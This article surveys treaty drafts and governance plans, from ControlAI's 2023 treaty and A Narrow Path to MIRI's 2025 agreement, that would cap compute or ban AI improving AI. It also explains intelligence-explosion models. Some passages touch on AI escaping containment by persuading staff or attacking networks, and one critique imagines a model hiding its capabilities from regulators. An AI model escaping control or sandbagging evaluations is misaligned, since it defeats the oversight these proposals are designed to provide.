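# Treaty drafts and governance plans that target AI self-improvement and automated AI research

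## AI that does AI research, and why treaty drafts limit computing power

Since 2023, several groups have drafted treaties and policy plans that would cap the computing power anyone may legally use to train an AI model. The groups want to halt AI development before AI systems can take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. They fear this could lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No government has yet signed such a treaty.

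The campaign group ControlAI published a treaty draft in 2023, and Andrea Miotti and co-authors followed it in 2024 with a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, sets out a pact led by the United States and China. Also in 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty, under which a pause would begin only when a danger sign appears. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published the same year, proposes limits on running AI as well as training it. Calls to restrict AI self-improvement directly, without a ceiling on computing power, followed in 2026.

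### How a model is made, and what FLOP measure

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts those numbers. Pre-training is one long run on an enormous body of data, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training follows in shorter rounds that teach the model to follow instructions or reason its way to an answer. People then run the finished model on their own tasks, which is called inference and does not change the parameters.

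A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. A chip's speed is a different measure, given in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, would take about 5,300 of these chips a week. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

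Inference also uses a lot of computing power. The chips that train a leading model can later run a vast number of copies of it at once. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate of "millions" from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. A model also tends to do better on a hard task when it uses more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. In the studies Ord cites, ten times more inference often improves results as much as three to ten times more pre-training.

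### Help, automated research and the closed loop

Debate about these drafts often conflates three situations that a law would have to distinguish. In the first, AI tools help human researchers who still do the work themselves, as when a programmer asks a chatbot for a few lines of code. In the second, AI can carry out the research by itself once a person has set the goal. In the third, a closed loop, AI systems would also choose the goals and build their own successors, which would then repeat the process.

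Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an experiment in which AI agents did much of the research but still relied on people. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of commercial size.

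The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not distinguish between these cases. Researchers at the evaluation group METR (2026) found that some authors apply it to any feedback from AI models to better AI models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for full autonomy. Anthropic uses it in the strict sense, for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human involvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that technical terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are also used for quite different ambitions. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is any loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps make still better AI. The loop is closed when no human directs it.

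A treaty needs something more testable than that. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives two thresholds from an expert workshop. Under the first, AI agents have automated most of a laboratory's research if the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving them up than by dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. Agents cross the second if they can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. A laboratory could meet the first threshold and still be far from the second.

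### The feedback argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects this and more than two dozen later formulations. Many of the recent ones start with a less capable machine than Good's, an AI that is as good at AI research as a human expert.

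Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and more are hard to find. A model that matched them could run in as many copies as the available chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers those copies could equal. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model spends roughly 5 × 10^5 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten for error either way, and assuming expert-level models would need no more computing power to run than today's, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

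That workforce then looks for better methods, such as more efficient training and inference or better data. These gains need no new hardware. A better chip takes years to reach a data centre, but a company can put an improved model to work on the next round of research almost at once. The search then speeds up again, either because the improved model is a better researcher or because the same chips can run more copies of it.

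Whether the process keeps accelerating or peters out depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which A is the quality of AI software and E the research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort increases progress, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next. Once AI does all of the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement then makes the next one come faster if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1. Central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times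 faster after about 17 months.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind this are thin. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to ideas may have been possible only because of the extra chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even full automation of research need not bring an explosion, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck can break the loop. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. By the paper's rough calibration, the feedback is too weak for acceleration to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

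Several things could limit how fast AI can improve itself. Some research tasks may resist automation, data may run short, and a large training run can take three months or more. The most important limit for a treaty is computing power, which AI research needs for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain that whether this limit would prevent an explosion depends on whether more thinking can substitute for experiments. The limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

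A treaty limit on the computing power used in training runs would slow AI self-improvement if progress depends on large experiments, but self-improvement would be slow in that case even without a treaty. The danger is greater if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the limit would then do less to reduce it.

### Why the line falls at automated research

Scher and colleagues expect AI to match humans in every cognitive domain before ASI arrives, and they want development to stop before any such system can automate AI research. Once one can, they argue, AI could reach substantially superhuman levels within months or a few years. Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other jobs, because the work is mostly digital and has clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

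Clymer and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the British and American safety institutes examined models only before their public release, and had no way to track the models that companies used internally for research. A company could therefore go through more than one round of improvement before officials saw the first. Negotiation is also slow. Anthropic, which would like the world to have the option of a pause, observes that earlier verification regimes, such as the one for intermediate-range nuclear missiles, took decades to build. People inside the companies might also lose control of the research, since those who do less of it have fewer chances to notice what is going wrong.

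In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a similar "red line", under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues object that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. This is already a practical problem at Anthropic, where AI now writes code faster than people can comfortably review it.

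Other critics doubt that any limit would be kept. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who sees "zero chance" of a slowdown. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing today. They expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the risk, but their technical arguments cannot settle that political prediction.

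### Why the limit is a number of FLOP

A treaty that bans dangerous capabilities directly is hard to apply in time. Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop such capabilities, and a test after training comes too late if the model is already dangerous. Computing power is easier to limit because a developer can estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run will use before starting it, and more FLOP generally bring more capability. Heim and Koessler add that an outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

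Limits on computing power are also easier to enforce because leading models need thousands of specialised, expensive chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, a 2025 paper, gives much the same reasons for treating computing power as a proxy for capability: it can be measured and detected, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated. Anthropic is less confident about detection, because it considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many legitimate uses.

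The EU and the US had adopted computing-power thresholds before most of the treaty drafts appeared, but for less restrictive purposes. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but advise against basing a model's final restrictions on computing power alone.

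A ceiling in a treaty does that. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows which scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. This is a fair argument for a low limit, but it does not make FLOP a better measure of danger. The measure also drifts, because each year's better methods get more capability out of the same computing power.

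### Existing models and the limits of a training ceiling

A ceiling on training restricts the making of new models. It does not count inference, which is what an existing model does when it reads papers, writes code and plans experiments. The thresholds in current law have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British regimes and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

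More inference can also make a model perform above the class its training compute puts it in. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that, with 10,000 times the usual inference, might perform like one trained with 10^27. In early 2025 many techniques stopped improving well before that point, although companies were quickly finding ways around the plateaus. Ord thinks adding inference to the legal threshold is harder than it sounds, because the limit would have to identify dangerous uses of a model rather than dangerous models, as a training limit does, and the same model may be harmless in one use and not in another.

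The ceiling would still limit self-improvement. After a model discovers a better training method, someone must use that method to train a better model, and the treaty would keep that training run small. But post-training needs little computing power. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computing power of pre-training, while improvements made after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Inference can also be used to improve training. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played with the help of a long search through possible moves, was then trained to predict the results of that search directly, and repeated the cycle. Ord thinks a similar cycle might produce explosive growth in the abilities of language models. How much of such a cycle a ceiling would cover depends on what the treaty counts as training. The preamble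 to the EU AI Act counts the generation of synthetic training data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training.

Scher and colleagues designed their draft, published in November 2025, to prevent training. They acknowledge that once a model exists that can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. By August 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

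## ControlAI's treaty draft of 2023 and A Narrow Path

ControlAI's treaty draft of November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would require each state to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a set amount of computing power, by both civilians and armed forces. The ban has no exception for existing models above the limit, so people could not go on using them as they could under a cap on training alone.

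Andrea Miotti, who worked at ControlAI and at the AI company Conjecture, wrote the draft with Akash Wasil of ControlAI. They took some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) urged the governments at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain was hosting at Bletchley Park that month, to work towards a global ceiling. They thought the AI companies' voluntary safety policies were no substitute, because each company decides for itself how much risk is worth taking.

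### Two thresholds and a ban on human-level AI

Miotti calls the ceiling the Moratorium Threshold and sets it at 10^24 FLOP. A lower Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP. Between the two, developers and users would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and estimates of how likely the system is to cause harm. Below 10^21 FLOP, a model's size would not trigger any duties under the treaty.

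Both levels are stand-ins for capability, but the draft also bans capability directly. States would prohibit any AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, however much computing power went into it. They would also prohibit superintelligence, which Miotti defines as AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all domains", a looser standard than being substantially better at every cognitive task. Applying either definition would require a test, and the draft doesn't include one. In 2026, one government could reasonably hold that the leading models already perform at human level on a wide variety of tasks, while another could deny it. The treaty would leave them to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

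Miotti and Wasil recommended a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which they estimated was around the size of ChatGPT. They wanted the ceiling close to the models of the day because GPT-4 already scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the head of Anthropic expected human-level AI within two or three years. They also thought a low ceiling would restrict little AI development, since the vast majority uses far less computing power. These are reasons for a low ceiling, but not for choosing 10^24 FLOP over 10^23. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, describes one by Bilge that sets the ceiling at 10^23.

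The middle band may be stricter than it looks. In Miotti and Wasil's version, a company working between the two thresholds would have to give positive evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptably low, much as American nuclear regulators limit the added risk of cancer near a reactor to 0.1%. At a minimum, it would need compelling evidence that its system will not deceive people of its own accord. Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence. A regulator who took the standard literally could therefore approve nothing above 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the official ceiling. One A100 chip would reach that total in just over five weeks.

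Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or shorter numbers. Read literally, the definition would not count most of the operations in a modern training run.

### How the ceiling would change, and what it leaves open

Miotti expects the ceiling to come down as training methods improve. States would meet in Geneva to review the treaty a year after it took effect, and at least once a year after that. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, which would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ceiling altogether once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until the agency existed, the yearly conference would have to adjust the thresholds itself. The articles on review don't specify how fast the ceiling must fall or what majority a conference would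 need to lower it. If the states disagreed, the ceiling would presumably stay where it was while algorithms improved.

Miotti's draft defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in method that makes advanced AI more capable, makes it cheaper or quicker to develop, or lets developers build it with less data or computing power. This fairly describes what automated AI research would produce, but none of the treaty's obligations uses the term. The article on reviewing the thresholds takes account of improvements in algorithms, but no article restricts the work of improving them. A company could lawfully use a permitted model to look for better training methods, as long as each training run stayed under the ceiling and nothing it built counted as human-level AI or otherwise as a severe security risk.

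It mostly commits states to creating means of enforcement later. Each state would report the amount and location of its advanced hardware held in "large concentrations", a phrase Miotti doesn't define. States would negotiate a protocol for independent inspectors and rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run or taking a model out of service. Miotti and Wasil suggest a drill in which a government has OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. A state that suspected someone of building a highly dangerous system would report it to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. Most of the companies that could exceed the ceiling are in those two countries.

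### MAGIC, the exempt laboratory

A month before the treaty draft came out, Miotti had co-published a proposal for an international laboratory that could exceed the ceiling. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to train advanced models above a set amount of computing power, for which the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. A global moratorium would make such training illegal everywhere else. Miotti and Wasil describe a closed site with an isolated network and security-cleared staff. Researchers from all the member states would study how to control powerful AI there, and MAGIC would set the thresholds and certify the national regulators who police the middle band.

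The treaty text does not mention MAGIC. Its agency would do research on highly powerful AI, but the ban on systems above the ceiling would apply to everyone, without exemption, until the agency lifted it. This conflicts with the policy paper that accompanied the treaty.

The difference matters because, as some early readers of the draft objected, the exemption undercuts the argument for a ceiling, which is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely. If so, an AI that escapes control is as dangerous when an international body built it as when a company or an army did. Setting the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP does not solve this problem. If that level is low enough to be certainly harmless, states will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if it is not, MAGIC cannot safely exceed it. The exemption is also a political problem, because people can accept a rule that nobody may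 cross a line but are less likely to accept one that lets a more responsible group cross it on their behalf.

Miotti and Wasil answered part of this objection by arguing that, with the ceiling in force, MAGIC would have no competitors and so no reason to hurry. It would build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. How well this answers the objection depends on whether MAGIC would need that evidence before any run above 10^24 FLOP or could train larger models to find it, and *Taking control* can be read either way. If MAGIC needs the evidence first, the exemption permits nothing for now, because nobody can produce it. If MAGIC can train larger models to look for the evidence, the objection stands, and a secure building is little protection against a system that can persuade people to let it out or attack the network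 from inside.

The two expected one major country, perhaps the United States or Britain, to impose a national ceiling by itself, a second summit to take up the treaty after six months, and most of the major AI powers to sign within a year of Bletchley Park, but none of this happened.

### The three phases of A Narrow Path

In October 2024 Miotti and co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that covers national law as well as a treaty. They wanted a response to the risk of extinction that would last at least 20 years and that states would agree on, rather than one that a single state imposed on the rest.

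Phase 0 of A Narrow Path, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately. If governments carry them out correctly, these measures should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, international institutions would keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue developers. Phase 2, Flourishing, is a research programme in which scientists would learn to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually build transformative AI and keep control of it.

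Most of what bears on self-improvement is in Phase 0. ControlAI put the same measures forward as a proposal for American law in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its coming AI Action Plan. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) contains four prohibitions:

- AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Nobody may develop or deploy an "unbounded" AI, meaning one without a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system will not use the capabilities that cause concern.
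- AI systems must not escape the environment assigned to them. They must not reach outside systems and networks even with permission, if the regulator judges that degree of access unsafe by design.
- AI systems must not improve other AI systems.

The prohibitions apply to models of any size, including those too small to need a licence. Unlike a compute ceiling, the last prohibition forbids an activity, so it would also apply to a company that trains no new models and only uses an existing one to do its research.

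ControlAI gives its reason in the same filing. The leading companies have said that once AI can automate AI research, they will hand much of that research over to it, and human researchers would then quickly lose their importance. ControlAI argues that after the handover, no company or country would control what happens.

### What counts as an AI improving an AI

Under ControlAI's 2025 filing, no AI may improve or build another, and the rule is aimed primarily at systems "not directly written by humans". That phrase goes back to "found systems", a term in *A Narrow Path* for systems that people discovered by mathematical optimization and did not write. A language model is a found system because its parameters come out of training. A compiler, a spreadsheet or a chess program with hand-written rules is not, because a person wrote down what it does.

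The ban in *A Narrow Path* applies only to found systems, which are programs that people did not write by hand. Hand-written code is exempt, even if it is an AI or tunes a model's settings.

The exemption was meant to answer an early critic, who doubted that the ban belonged in a safety plan. The critic thought it would address few threats that the other prohibitions miss, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or, if legislators narrowed it, too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the definition of found systems makes the ban much less burdensome, because the ban then applies to a very small subset of AI activity and leaves most innocuous software alone. But found systems include ChatGPT and nearly every other AI product that people now find useful.

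Both sides have a point, because the definition exempts most software, which is hand-written, but hardly any of the systems that could speed up AI research, which are language models. By ControlAI's reasoning, restricting those systems is the purpose of the ban. The ban would be more disruptive now than in 2024, however, because it would stop AI from doing research at companies such as Anthropic, where it now does more of the work. It would probably also end some routine methods, such as training one model on another's answers.

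How much further the ban would go depends on what counts as "improve". If a chatbot fixing a line in a training script counts, the ban covers the ordinary use of coding assistants at any company that makes AI. Elsewhere in the same filing, ControlAI proposes that the regulator prohibit "autonomous self-improvement", which is much narrower. Under that wording, AI could do most of a laboratory's research as long as a person set the goals. The critic's dilemma applies here too, because the broad wording is hard to pass, while the narrow one allows most of what ControlAI fears.

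The word "written" is also becoming less clear, because language models now write a large share of the code in AI laboratories. If a model writes a conventional program that searches for better training methods, no human wrote that program, but no optimization procedure found it either. The 2025 wording would forbid the program, while the definition in *A Narrow Path* might not. The model that wrote it was still found by an optimization procedure, so a regulator could target the model's role instead, if the regulator knew about it.

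### Licences and their levels

ControlAI would combine the prohibitions with three licences, using compute thresholds given in its filing. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. To get one, it would submit a detailed risk management plan, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves unacceptably dangerous. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, the speed of about 320 A100 chips. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant capability.

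Whereas the 2023 treaty required development to stop at 10^24 FLOP, the filing lets a developer go past 10^25 FLOP, ten times that limit, if the regulator accepts its plan. The four prohibitions are now meant to rule out the worst systems instead of a compute limit, and the licences mainly help the regulator decide where to look.

The application licence partly covers what happens to a model after its main training run. ControlAI intends it to catch modifications that make an approved model more capable, which a threshold on training alone could miss. It may not catch a developer that uses its own model in-house, because the licence is for people developing applications, and a laboratory that uses a model to develop its successor may have no application to declare. The plan relies on the ban to cover that case.

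### Regulators, shutdowns and the international bodies

*A Narrow Path* calls for each country to have its own regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The regulator could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, have teams dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments in any country, adds that a regulator could delete the AI systems of a developer that breaks one of the prohibitions. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns.

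In 2025, ControlAI proposed turning the US AI Safety Institute into such a regulator and moving it out of the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would run it, with staggered terms and Senate confirmation, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from the companies it regulates could pay for it.

A shutdown order is useful only if someone can carry it out quickly. *A Narrow Path* would at first give that job to cloud providers and AI developers, who would have to build the means to cut off a model or a customer. One reader of the plan pointed out that a company loses money each time it does this and may hesitate. The reader suggested that the regulator control the switch and that companies sue for damages if the regulator uses it needlessly. The plan includes something similar for later, "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are controls built into chips that could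 let an authority limit what the chips do without waiting for the company.

A Narrow Path also proposes a treaty and, in Phase 1, permanent international bodies above the national regulators. One of these bodies, GUARD, is a joint AI research project that would take the role proposed for MAGIC in 2023, and competing projects would be banned. The objection to an exempt laboratory therefore applies to GUARD too, unless its rules on evidence are stricter than those Miotti and Wasil described for MAGIC.

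### Better algorithms on unlicensed machines

The ban on AIs improving AIs depends on the regulator noticing violations, but the compute licence lets it monitor only large data centres. Soon after *A Narrow Path* came out, a critic called this its main weakness, because it is hard to block better algorithms by monitoring data centres. A researcher can test many ideas on a few dozen chips, well below 10^17 FLOP per second, and the result may be a few pages of code that anyone can copy. If small experiments are enough for AI research to progress, most of the forbidden activity could take place on machines that need no licence.

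ControlAI has since made much the same argument itself against someone else's policy, a ban on new data centres in the United States. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which ControlAI published in 2026, Leahy and Alfour oppose the ban partly because companies would respond by putting their money and talent into algorithms. They cite the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy on GPT-2, an early language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. As algorithms improve, they write, existing data centres could run ever more powerful models, possibly including superintelligence.

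GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the cost has fallen by roughly 60% a year on average. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, so a ceiling in FLOP would not have to fall as fast to keep up. But it would still have to fall substantially at every yearly review, and any state whose companies had just built something under the old ceiling would oppose the change.

The same objection applies less strongly to *A Narrow Path*, because the plan does not rely only on thresholds. It also makes it illegal to use AI to search for algorithms, which a data-centre ban does not cover. Such a law can work without constant surveillance if the people who would break it are few and have a lot to lose. Leading AI companies are large and have many employees who might report them, and the 2023 draft already included protection for whistleblowers. The law would be much less effective against a small group with a downloaded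 model and a few rented chips.

A laboratory could also stay under the training level itself by training several models, each below 10^25 FLOP, and merging them into a more capable one after the auditors have left. It could buy chips on the grey market, or use extra inference to get more out of a modest model. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came close to leading Western models in 2025 with far less training compute, which suggests that the level was becoming a worse guide to capability even for companies not trying to evade it.

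### The red-teaming of 2025, and Chinese regulators

ControlAI invited criticism of this kind in June 2025 by taking part in a policy sprint run by the research organisation Apart Research, in which participants looked for the plan's weak points. One entry, *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), examines all six of the plan's policies. It corrects definitions that were too vague, then argues that the policies on AI capabilities are technically unsound and that states need more incentives to sign.

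Another critique from the sprint, on how the plan would work in China, also concerns incentives. China's two main AI regulators, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, enforce rules selectively, in campaigns that follow state or Party priorities. A regulator with so little independence would be poorly placed to shut down a laboratory that the leadership considered important to the country. The critic expects the rules to erode gradually under pressure from the central government, local officials and industry. A regulator might first accept a report that slightly understates a training run, then a test in which a model hides what it can do, until a laboratory is close to superintelligence and the regulator either does not know or is complicit.

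Local government could make this worse. Chinese officials earn promotion through growth and investment, and an AI laboratory brings both. The campaign against air pollution that began in 2013 is a precedent. Officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

The critic leaves open the possibility of a treaty with China. China's civil nuclear industry has a good record by most accounts, although its regulators sit within Party-led ministries. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects plants there alongside the Chinese authorities, and the arrangement depends more on technical competence and outside checks than on the regulators' independence. The critic suggests that an AI treaty should require the same competence and checks.

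This seems right, and not only for China. A regulator anywhere would come under pressure if its government believed that national security depended on one company's next model. The staggered terms of ControlAI's American commission protect it more against a change of president than against a president and Senate who agree that the company should go ahead. Outside inspection depends less on the government's goodwill, but it needs inspectors who can recognise a violation. That is far harder for a ban on AI research than for a nuclear plant, where inspectors can measure the material.

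The hardest problem in the critique is that a state's interests change. China has had trouble producing the best chips at scale, so for now it has reason to stay on good terms with the countries that supply them. Once it can make its own, it has less to lose by leaving the treaty. The United States, which is already ahead, may see little reason to sign. *A Narrow Path* addresses defection by states in Phase 1, when the treaty is already in place, but the critic wants the penalties and rewards settled at the start. The rewards could include access to advanced chips and safety-tested models, and a promise to share the profits of any safe and highly capable AI that a member develops.

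### ControlAI's position in 2026

ControlAI has moved some way towards these critics. Leahy and Alfour want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence under a rule of "trust, but verify", in which rival states check on one another. This relies less on the independence of any national regulator. The agreements' provisions would take effect only when enough states have joined, so that no state has to go first. They propose escalating penalties for states that break the rules, including export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain level and sanctions on those that automate too much of their economy. They also recognise a right of self-defence against a country that pursues superintelligence.

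In 2023, Miotti and Wasil wanted the United States and Britain to go first by immediately imposing a national ceiling on training, as a foundation for the treaty. Leahy and Alfour reject a one-sided halt to data-centre construction as "unilateral disarmament". They think a country should ban superintelligence even if it does so alone, but they distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the tools and resources critical to building it. These include computing power and today's AI systems, which have uses in war, science and business, so a country that gave up any of them by itself would lose strength to its rivals. This reasoning applies to a limit on training as well as to a limit on construction.

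An AI system that automates AI research is not itself superintelligent. Under this division, Leahy and Alfour would presumably class it as a precursor, which states would regulate and monitor. *A Narrow Path* would have banned using AI for such research outright. Leahy and Alfour do not specify a level of automation or computing power at which regulation would become prohibition.

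## MIRI's draft agreement: the training ceiling and the control of chips

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It covers enforcement in more detail than ControlAI's 2023 draft, which left most of that to later negotiation. They want AI progress to stop "before the creation of AGI systems that could automate AI research". They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that performs at human level in all cognitive domains.

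An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that ASI built with present methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* restated the articles in plain language in May 2026. In July 2026, Scher and colleagues published the main paper, without the articles, in the proceedings of a conference on AI safety. The limits on training stayed the same throughout.

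The articles define ASI as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that, and Article II makes the test unnecessary. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, members must assume that it is trying to build ASI, a presumption that Miotti's ban on human-level AI lacked. Inspectors only have to establish how large the training run was, and the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model would have been harmless.

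### What developers may train

Under Article IV, no member may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP or permit one on its territory. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training. Any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training, so developers could not get around the ceiling by continuing to train their existing large models. A developer needs approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and can carry out smaller ones without telling anyone.

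The definitions are stricter than those in earlier drafts. A training run is any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and repeated self-play. A developer must count its FLOP both as equivalent 16-bit operations and as the total in whatever format it used, then report the higher figure. This removes the advantage that a developer could gain under Miotti's 32-bit definition by training with shorter numbers. The articles do not specify whether the FLOP from successive runs on the same model are added together. If they are not, a developer could improve an old model in many steps, each below the limit.

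To get approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government submits all the training code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts, and either can ask for changes. During training, officials can request copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour worry them. They may look at the data only under supervision, and inspectors may not take any storage devices away.

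The developer may also use only methods on an approved list. MIRI says the list would probably contain methods that existed before the agreement took effect. If inspectors found a newer method in the code, they would have evidence that someone had broken the agreement's separate ban on certain AI research.

Officials can exempt activities they consider safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and the articles set no upper limit. This leaves a lot to the officials' judgement, since a large general-purpose model is also useful in medicine.

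### The reasons for the numbers

Scher and colleagues warn that readers should treat all their numbers "only as guesses". They set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP because that is slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was still near the state of the art in August 2025. They do not expect a model trained below the ceiling with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and they wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve. A training run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars.

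MIRI calls the ceiling a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train ASI with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. Companies can use small training runs to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but they can't reliably infer its practical abilities from that score. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake.

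The training ceiling leaves little room for better algorithms. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after publication, and it cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and that year has already passed. After two years, the developer could match a 2025 run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI thinks the recent trend is even faster. A government that adopted the draft today would need a lower ceiling to get the margin MIRI intended.

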